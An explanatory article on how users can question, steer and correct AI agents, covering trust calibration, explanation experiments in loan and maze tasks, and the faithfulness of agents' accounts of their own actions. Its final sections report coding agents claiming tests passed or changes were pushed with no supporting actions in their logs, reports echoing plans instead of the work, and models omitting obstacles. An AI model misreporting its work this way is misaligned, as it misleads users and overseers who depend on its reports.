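# Transparency and scrutability of AI agents for their users

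## What it means to question, steer and correct an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal a person has given it. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, an agent can look up the flights, choose one, enter the passenger's details and pay. Most current agents pair a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. They run in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta's research lab FAIR, similarly defines agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them autonomously toward a set objective.

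Suppose a user asks an agent to book a long weekend in Lisbon in May for under €600. Before the agent spends any money, the user may want to know what it intends to do and why, including why it chose a Thursday flight and whether the €600 covers the hotel. Many agents answer some of these questions in advance by showing a plan, the list of steps they propose to take. The user also has to decide how much the agent may do alone, which is its autonomy setting. One traveller lets it search freely but wants an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action, before each payment. Another lets it pay without asking, up to a spending limit. If the agent books the wrong weekend, the user has to notice the mistake, stop the agent and undo the booking. The mistake is easy to miss because a confirmation for the wrong weekend looks just like one for the right weekend. Even if the user notices,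 a hotel booking is reversible if it has free cancellation, but a non-refundable fare can't be recovered.

Personal agents that run such errands reached a large public in the autumn of 2026. In September Meta launched Muse, an agent that "books, buys and negotiates", as Constantin reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and just over 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. So roughly a million people used Muse in a given week without prompting it, which fits the description in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) of an agent that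 helps people "proactively". On 2 December OpenAI opened its rival agents, called Dots, to users in Europe and to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan (they had previously needed the $100 plan). Dots browse, send email and make purchases, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, notes that their reach depends on which accounts the user connects.

### Transparency and scrutability

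Transparency is how much of an agent's plans, actions and reasons the user can see. Scrutability is the user's ability to question and check what the screen shows, and to change the agent's behaviour as a result. A travel-booking agent that displays "compared 14 flights, chose the 11:40, paid" is fairly transparent. It becomes scrutable when the user can ask why it didn't choose the cheaper 6:15 flight, learn that it had stored a preference against early departures, delete that preference and have it search again.

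The idea is older than language models. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, worked on user models, the records a program keeps of a person's presumed knowledge, preferences and goals. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper. The program has inferred that Jane likes films about Flipper the dolphin, and she wonders why. To answer her, the program has to show both the stored preference and the history behind it. She may have rated several animal films highly, or ordered some from an online service that passed the information on. Kay's strongest reason for wanting this is that users should be able to feel in control. Someone who knows that a program has adapted a page to them will naturally wonder what other readers see and whether they are missing anything.

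*Learner Control*, a longer paper by Kay on teaching software, distinguishes more sharply between showing students a model and letting them question it. Some programs of the time had a "skillometer", a display of the software's running estimate of the student's progress. Kay calls it a good first step, but it gives only limited access to the underlying model. A scrutable model lets students see how the program reached its conclusions about them. They should also be able to correct the model and experiment with it, for instance by pretending to know far more than they do, watching how the simulated teacher reacts, and then undoing the change.

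She also saw that people cannot correct an entry they do not understand. For example, a pupil who opens a model of their own arithmetic may find an entry called "minuend" (the number being subtracted from). Modern agents present the same difficulty, because an agent's trace (the record of its steps, stated reasons, tool use and screenshots) can easily run to pages of such entries.

Agents are in one respect harder to question than Jane's newspaper. Kay designed her user models to store each conclusion with the evidence for it, so the system could explain a conclusion by looking up that evidence. A language model keeps no such record. When the traveller asks why it chose the 11:40, the model generates new text, which may or may not describe what drove the choice.

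Current design guidance spreads Kay's demands over several headings. D'Oro and colleagues set out six principles, one for each letter of ADEPTS:

- **Actuation:** the agent carries out tasks within the permissions the user has granted.
- **Disambiguation:** it asks about the goal whenever uncertainty could change the outcome.
- **Evaluation:** it tracks its progress and answers questions, so that the user can understand the situation or take back control.
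- **Personalization:** it learns the user's preferences and respects them.
- **Transparency:** it exposes its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions.
- **Safety:** it prevents harm to people, data or property before and during the work.

The framework's six principles cover questioning and steering, but none, as worded, requires that a user be able to reverse what the agent did. The principles propose what agents should be capable of, without experimental evidence that users fare better when an agent meets them. According to the framework, its principles may also conflict, since a better-performing agent may be more of a black box.

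### Direct control or delegation

While Kay was working out how people might correct software that acts on a model of them, others disputed whether software should act for people at all. Shneiderman and Maes debated this question at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997).

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse each step. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the days each had waited for a decision on treatment. Odd lines on the chart, which his team first took for a bug, turned out to be drug busts in a single county, where everyone was brought in on the same day and put on treatment plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such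 a pattern, whereas a person can see it in a tenth of a second. His larger concern was that users should be able to predict what the system would do and therefore be willing to take responsibility for it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, thought that people had too many things to keep track of for this approach to keep working, and that an overloaded person has to delegate. She compared an agent to a human travel agent, who buys a ticket based on the client's known preferences. She would not fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. For Maes, delegation meant giving up some control over details and keeping the rest. In Kasbah, an online marketplace that her group built, a user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand U2 album within two months, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until the deadline was near. These instructions were in effect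 an autonomy setting, because the agent negotiated within limits the user had set.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman held similar positions. Maes said that agents would succeed only if users could understand them and never felt out of control, and that people must be able to bypass the agent whenever they want. Shneiderman said he could have written her last slide. He accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

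Maes and Shneiderman did not settle the question of high-stakes uses. When a questioner asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had kept to applications where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot tell what an automatic system will do in an emergency tend to switch it off, even when it would have helped. Agents that spend money and delete files go beyond the low-risk applications Maes chose, and some have already destroyed data their users needed.

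Shneiderman added a story to the printed version of the debate. A colleague had photographed it with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost every picture was blurred. The camera focused only on a small area in the centre of the frame, which the colleague did not know. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the colleague as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no useful feedback. In disputes about agents today, people assign blame in much the same ways.

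### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for how people depend on such machines comes largely from aviation and process control. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A traveller may distrust the agent's choice of flight but approve it because the fare expires in five minutes. Another may trust the agent completely but book by hand because connecting the accounts is too much trouble. Lee and See list time pressure, workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a survey in which people say they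 trust an agent is weak evidence of how they will use it.

Users can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output or action when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right. For example, operators in some paper mills refused automatic controllers that could have helped them.

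Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They add two refinements that are important for agents, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with the system's capability. It has high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, someone might trust an agent to find flights but not to interpret visa rules. Fully calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, requires all three.

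This example shows why trusting an agent more is not the same as trusting it well. Three people each give the same agent 100 bookings to make, and it gets 80 of each person's bookings right. Ana accepts every result. Ben checks each result and rejects 20, of which 16 are wrong. Cleo has read that the agent is right 80% of the time, so she accepts 80 results chosen at random.

| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
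|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Cleo | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Ana relies on the agent most and ends up with 20 bad bookings. Ben relies on it less and does better. Cleo accepts as often as Ben but does worse than Ana, because knowing the agent's average doesn't help her judge an individual booking. Ben has resolution, the ability to tell good bookings from bad ones, and he needs some way to inspect individual results to get it.

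Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The transparency principle in ADEPTS is slightly at odds with this advice because it calls for disclosure deep enough "to inform oversight and to build trust", and a display that makes Ben more like Ana also builds trust.

Users also find it harder to calibrate their trust in agents than in most tools. People can watch a warning light without obeying it, but Lee and See point out that they can observe automation that carries out actions only by letting it act. Someone who never uses an agent therefore learns nothing that would give them reason to trust it more. Users who already trust it highly may check it less often and miss the occasional faults that ought to lower their trust.

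People disagree about what this means for releasing agents. Some argue that agents can be deployed responsibly only once inspection, user education and attention to social and cultural context are in place. Others argue that reliability and automated checks, such as a second AI model that reviews each action, protect users better than anything that depends on users' vigilance.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports the first position. It reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and finds that the research often favours technical precision over social and ethical considerations. It also notes that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a property of the system and for the user's perception of it, and improving one need not improve the other. But a gap in the literature does not show that agents released without the missing work do harm.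 Lee and See themselves offer support for the second position, observing that the most reliable automation sometimes needs algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. They leave open how often a simpler, less capable system would be the better choice.

Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how long checks take, how often the agent is wrong and how long errors take to fix. Suppose that, for Ana and Ben, a bad booking takes an hour to fix and booking by hand takes 20 minutes, and that Ben needs 3 minutes to check each result. Over 100 bookings, Ana loses 20 hours to errors. Ben loses 15 hours and 40 minutes, counting his checks, the 20 trips he books himself and the 4 errors he misses. If each check takes 6 minutes, Ben loses 20 hours and 40 minutes and would have done better not to check, like Ana. If the agent improves until it is right 98% of the time, Ana loses 2 hours,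 while Ben, at 3 minutes a check, spends 5 hours on checking alone. Even if he catches both errors, checking saves time only if each error would take nearly three hours or more to fix. A wrong hotel booking rarely takes that long, but a deleted database can take far longer.

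## Questioning an AI adviser about its advice: a loan-approval experiment

A person who can question an adviser should be better at telling its good advice from its bad. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged loan applications with an AI's help. ("XAI" means explainable AI, the study of how to show why a model produced its output.) The AI only made recommendations, and the person made every decision. This setup is much simpler than an agent that books flights, but it let the researchers count how often people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice.

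### Ten applications and five ways to ask why

Each participant judged ten applications. An application listed eleven facts, such as the applicant's income, the loan's size and whether there was a credit history. The participant first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three facts that had mattered most. The participant then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendations came from a conventional machine-learning classifier, and He and colleagues chose the ten cases so that it was right on seven and wrong on three. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got about 60% right, so the AI, at 70%, was somewhat more accurate than people working alone. Participants earned £4, plus five pence for each correct decision.

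The five groups differed in what they could find out about a recommendation. One group got no explanation at all. Another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation:

- a ranking of the facts that counted most for this applicant
- the smallest change to the application that would flip the recommendation
- a tool for editing the application and running the model again
- a chart of how one fact affects the model's predictions in general
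- the sequence of steps in a decision tree that led to the recommendation

Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, where they picked questions from buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the chat also led users back to the three facts they had named, so they could compare their reasons with the AI's. The last group could type anything to an agent built on the language model GPT-4. The agent chose among the same explanation tools and put the results into words.

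### Counting good and bad changes of mind

Switching to the AI's answer helps people when their own answer was wrong and hurts them when it was right. Overall accuracy combines these effects, so He and colleagues measured correct switching and correct resistance separately. Correct switching ("relative positive AI reliance") is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Correct resistance ("relative positive self-reliance") is the share of cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their own answer.

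Suppose that Dana judges ten applications and gets six right on her own. The AI is right on seven.

| Dana's first answer | AI's advice | Applications | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Switches on 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | Keeps her answer on 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer |

Her correct switching is 2/3, or 0.67, and her correct resistance is 1/2, or 0.50. She ends with seven right answers: four where she and the AI agreed, two where she switched and one where she kept her own answer.

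Suppose that a fluent explainer persuades Dana to follow the AI every time. Her correct switching rises to 3/3 and her correct resistance falls to 0/2. She still gets seven applications right, because she gains one by switching and loses one by giving in. Anyone looking only at her accuracy would conclude that the explainer had made no difference.

The experiment came out much like this:

| Group | Correct switching | Correct resistance | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Average minutes |
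|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Scripted chat on the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 62 |

With the language-model chat, correct resistance fell from 0.57 to 0.11. Correct switching rose from 0.35 to 0.48, but that difference is not statistically significant. Only the ordinary scripted chat, at 0.60, led to clearly more correct switching than no explanation. Accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 and did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

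These averages also show how poorly people chose which advice to reject. Each decision had only two possible answers, so a group's accuracy and its agreement with the AI together determine how many right and wrong recommendations it rejected. The group without explanations rejected 2.6 recommendations in ten, of which about 0.9 were wrong. The language-model group rejected 1.1 in ten, of which about 0.2 were wrong. So roughly 35% of the recommendations rejected by the group without explanations were wrong, compared with 18% for the language-model group and between 30% and 36% for the other three groups. Rejecting advice at random would have given 30%. In Lee and See's terms, no group had much resolution, and the language-model group, which was free to ask anything, had the least.

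The language-model result calls for some caution. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data, but added this group later as a follow-up. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations, so each resistance score rests on at most three cases. But the dashboard and the scripted chats were part of the original plan, and they too cut correct resistance by about half or more.

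These people may have been reasonable to give in, since someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, better than any group managed. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) make a related argument against judging reliance by how each case turns out. They imagine two loan applicants with identical files, both of whom the AI rates as unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, accepting the advice was appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when the person can expect the AI to do better than they would alone. By that standard, the groups given explanations moved in a sensible direction. But the explanations were supposed to help people spot the bad recommendations, and they didn't.

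### Why an explanation can feel better than it is

Nor did the chats teach people much about the model. As an objective test, He and colleagues compared the three facts that each participant named as most important with a ranking calculated from the model itself. The language-model group matched that ranking worse than any other explained group, even though its members called it up more often than people using the scripted chats did. (The test is imperfect, since a participant could know what the model weighed and still disagree with it.)

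The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the conversational interface improved understanding. That claim is based on participants' ratings of their own understanding, and even those did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. How well participants felt they understood the features had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.05), while their objective understanding scores had a correlation of 0.33. People who scored high on either measure were more likely to follow wrong advice.

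He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this term in 2002 for people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how things work. Most of us think we know how a zip works until someone asks us to explain it. On this account, a fluent answer about why the AI turned an applicant down makes users feel that they understand the model, and they take that feeling as a sign that the recommendation is sound.

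The results fit this account, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would have people rate their understanding, explain the model in their own words and then rate themselves again, to see whether the ratings drop. The results could also have other causes. The language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on a study for which He and colleagues had set the pay at half an hour's work, so participants may have become too tired to keep arguing. Some may also have treated the chat as a second adviser, since they asked for its own opinion of the applicant.

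People may also stop asking for explanations before they get one they understand. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explanation as a search, in which the explainer tries ideas one by one until it reaches one that the listener already knows and can build on. If the explainer has N ideas, K of them shared with the listener, and every idea connects to every other, the search takes N/(K + 1) tries on average. With 100 ideas, that is 4 tries if 24 are shared and 20 if only 4 are. Each try takes time, so even a rational listener with an honest explainer may give up and rely on trust instead. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from data on people, but in the loan experiment few members of the language-model group asked for more than three explanations per application.

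### Bad advice in other experiments

Other tasks have produced similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answers were wrong.

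Wrong advice can mislead people even without an explanation. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer questions about meal planning for diabetes before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, a participant had the right answer and the AI then suggested a wrong one. The participant ended up wrong in 94 of them. That is a correct resistance of 0.54, close to the 0.57 of the loan group that got no explanation.

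People have limited time and attention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that they may accept an AI's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most of the proposed remedies into two groups, those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The loan experiment tried mainly to improve understanding. Some of the more successful experiments made the AI's answer easier to check.

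### Explanations that make errors cheap to find

If people skip checks because checking is hard work, they should check more when it gets easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a written list of turns. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

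Most people can find the exit on a 10-by-10 grid themselves, so the highlighted line saves them little effort. Finding the exit on a 50-by-50 grid is slow, but following a line until it hits a wall is quick. A written list of turns is harder to use because the reader has to trace it onto the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. This may be why many earlier experiments, whose explanations saved people no effort, had found no benefit.

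Fok and Weld argued more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the answer. It did in five tasks, including mazes and trivia, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, so did people who had seen only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

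A study of lending is among the 21 failures. This is unsurprising, because a loan officer who learns that the model gave income a lot of weight still doesn't know whether this applicant will repay. The AI can be wrong even when its reason is plausible. A user who notices a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch, because the AI may be right anyway.

An AI adviser that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its explanations. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI names the right category for only 10% of images, but its explanations let a person see immediately whether it is right. Someone who would get 80% right alone can accept the AI's correct answers and categorize the other images unaided. They would get 80% of the remaining 90% right, for a total of 82%.

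Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A path through a maze is open or blocked however the AI found it. (For an agent that has already acted, whether its stated reasons are true is a question of its own.)

The argument is weak in that Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, and the studies they compared differed in many other ways. The successful tasks also had definite answers, which may have contributed to their success. In addition, no explanation can settle some questions at the time of the decision. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on what happens after the loan.

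### Making people think before they accept

Another approach changes what people must do before they can act on an explanation, rather than the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own decision first or wait 30 seconds.

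When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the explanation straight away followed the AI 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% right on the same meals. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%).

The forcing designs also had drawbacks. People found them more complex, and when the AI erred, participants tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and liked more. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited. Their success rate when the AI erred rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

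Everyone in the loan experiment had to decide alone before seeing the advice, which is one of these devices. People who got explanations still abandoned most of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The scripted chat also made users compare their own reasons with the AI's, but it did no better than the ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues also had the AI ask some participants questions about its suggestion to make them reflect. This did not significantly improve their accuracy, though showing the AI's confidence did. However, each version of their experiment had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

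### Pointing to evidence, and choosing the moment

Trivia experts handle AI advice much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents in two tournaments. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Teams that started out right switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the loan results, because it also counts questions on which the AIs were right. Under-reliance was more common, with teams that started out wrong failing to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time.

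Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. On one question, an AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right, because that AI's explanation cited the text of the question. A player can compare a citation with the question in a few seconds, which fits Fok and Weld's theory. But Gor and colleagues observed these choices without controlling them, so AIs that cite clues may simply be better AIs. Players were also drawn to explanations that merely contained quotations, which were not among the best signs of a right answer, so an AI that quotes often could gain unwarranted trust.

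The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave laypeople 30 science questions and doctors 30 cases to diagnose, and told them the right answer after each one. The participants then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

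So Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI explain its advice only when trust was below 5, and give reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When the user and the AI disagreed at first, explanations given at low trust cut under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. Reasons for doubt given at high trust cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. Supporting explanations on every problem worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy. In a smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, adjusting to the user's trust raised accuracy from 58% to 68% when trust was very low or very high.

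The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. The researchers' best estimate of trust from the record of past problems correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5. Few people outside an experiment will rate their trust after each task, and few will learn straight away whether the advice was right. The method also conflicts with transparency, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, because a system that explains itself only to users who doubt its advice shows less to everyone else. One way to avoid this would be to leave the explanation off the screen but let any user ask for it.

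### Testing the system instead of explaining it

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think that explaining opaque models after the fact is a mistake altogether. Their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists 13 problems with it, including what they regard as a paradox. Such an explanation usually comes from a simpler stand-in for the model, or from estimates of how much each input counted, like the ranking of facts in the loan experiment. If the stand-in matched the model completely, the model would no longer be opaque and would need no explaining, but if it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful somewhere, or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

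They propose that qualified experts test and certify AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, so that people can rely on a system because of its record. This supports the view that reliability and automated checks should come before inspection by users. The loan experiment is a good argument for that view, since accepting every recommendation would have produced better results than any of the five groups achieved.

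But a certificate describes a system's average performance, so it wouldn't help a loan officer any more than it helped Cleo with her bookings. Where errors have serious consequences, a person or another program still has to check individual results.

How much an explanation helps with that depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI support in general. An agent that has picked the 11:40 to Lisbon because it is the cheapest flight with a bag included can show the fares side by side, and the traveller can check them in seconds. If it has picked a hotel because "it suits your taste", the traveller has nothing to check. Explanation seems to help when it lets a user test the answer with less effort than working it out again, and when the user knows enough to do so and has enough at stake to bother.

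## Asking an agent why it acted: whether its account can be believed

A traveller whose agent has just booked the 11:40 flight to Lisbon may ask what it was trying to do. She may also ask what steps it took, such as which sites it searched and when it paid. She may want a reason that would justify the 11:40 over the 6:15, or she may want to know what process inside the model led it to pick that flight. The agent answers all of these questions in the same fluent prose, but it can be right about one and wrong about another.

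Suppose an agent planned to compare four airlines and book the cheapest fare with a bag included. One airline's site did not load, so the agent compared three and booked the 11:40 flight. It then reported that it had compared four airlines and chosen the cheapest fare with a bag. The agent misreported both its steps and its reason. The 11:40 flight was the cheapest of the three, but the agent picked it because it was at the top of the results page, and would have picked any flight listed there.

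An agent might tell a traveller that it booked a flight because of the price. The traveller could check the steps it reports against a log of the sites it visited, and the reason it gives against the fares. To learn how the agent chose the flight, someone would have to reorder the search results and run it again. If it then books a different flight, price didn't determine its choice.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the process that produced the output. Fok and Weld argued that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, but it does matter when a user relies on the explanation to predict later ones. Suppose an agent tells a traveller that it chose a booking on price, when it actually picked the top search result. If she believes the explanation, she will let the agent book alone, and one day it will book an expensive option because that is the top result.

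Models have failed tests of this kind. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites that work and studies a model's written reasoning only as something people read, not as a faithful record of the model's computation.

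An agent's steps are much easier to check than its process, because the software that runs the agent usually logs every action.

### What coding agents report about their own work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents said with what their logs show. It uses a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

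A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report of what it did. The model writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software writes the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. They sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into the same six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they matched each claim to an action in the log by file name or command. If the claim gave neither, they asked a model to judge the match.

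The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

These figures sound worse than they are. Each claim could match at most one action, so four claims about 59 actions can cover no more than 7% of them, even if every claim is true. Similarly, a reconstruction that listed four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. Both measures mostly reflect how short the reports are. They also count all actions equally, though a report that mentioned deleting a folder and left out twenty file reads would be a good one. About 0.3% of the actions matched patterns for commands that are hard or impossible to reverse, such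 as deleting a folder with everything in it.

A sparse report is also a poor warning that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. (The paper's abstract treats this as no difference.)

### Claims with no action behind them

False claims are more serious than gaps. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but its log shows that it only read and searched files and never ran a test. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the last action in its log was a check of which files had changed. A third reported creating pull request 117 (a request to merge code into a project), but its log contains no command that creates one. Other claims match the logs. An agent that said it had posted a review comment on pull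 request 22 had run the command to post it.

The study does not show how common false claims are. The model used to check the claims classified 35.3% of them as unsupported, but when the researchers classified 99 of the same claims by hand, without seeing the model's results, they agreed with it on only 56%. The model had classified 66 of those claims as supported, and the researchers classified 36 that way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than 35.3%. The hand check does not give a better estimate, because it covered only claims that file names and commands could not settle. An unsupported claim may also be true, for example if the developer ran the tests in another window.

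Most of the unsupported claims that the researchers checked by hand were about outcomes. For example, an agent would report that "all tests pass" when it had taken no action that would have produced that outcome. About a third of all claims in the reports are about outcomes, which are usually what the user most wants to know.

### When the agent leaves its plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured divergence from a plan as the share of its steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the program and run the tests, but it actually reads two files, edits the program and reads another file. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1/3, or 0.33. The average divergence across sessions was 0.36, and agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps on average.

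Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent should depart from its plan when, for example, it finds the bug somewhere unexpected.

But the agent's report may not reflect the change. Suppose the agent in the example writes that it read the settings, edited the program and ran the tests. All three claims fit the plan, but only two fit the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract the share that fits the log from the share that fits the plan, which here gives 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive result means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median across sessions was zero, but the figure rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55). They conclude that reports match the work when the agent keeps to its plan and resemble the plan more closely than the work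 when it doesn't.

This result follows partly from how the measure is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't match the plan more closely than it matches the log, however the agent writes it. Sessions in which agents kept to their plans are therefore weaker evidence about whether agents report honestly than the paper suggests. The sessions in which agents strayed furthest are better evidence, and there the reports did match the plan more closely than they matched the log. Even in those sessions, the comparison covers only types of action, so if an agent planned to edit one file and edited another, the two count as a match.

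A report that repeats the agent's plan line by line should not reassure a user who has seen the plan, because it would read the same whether the agent did everything it planned or the model wrote the report largely from the plan.

### Obstacles left out and results overstated

An agent can also leave out a fact that would have changed the user's mind, such as that the airline site did not load. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the models' system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.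 So a model can improve, or at least get no worse in most respects, while becoming less forthcoming about what went wrong.

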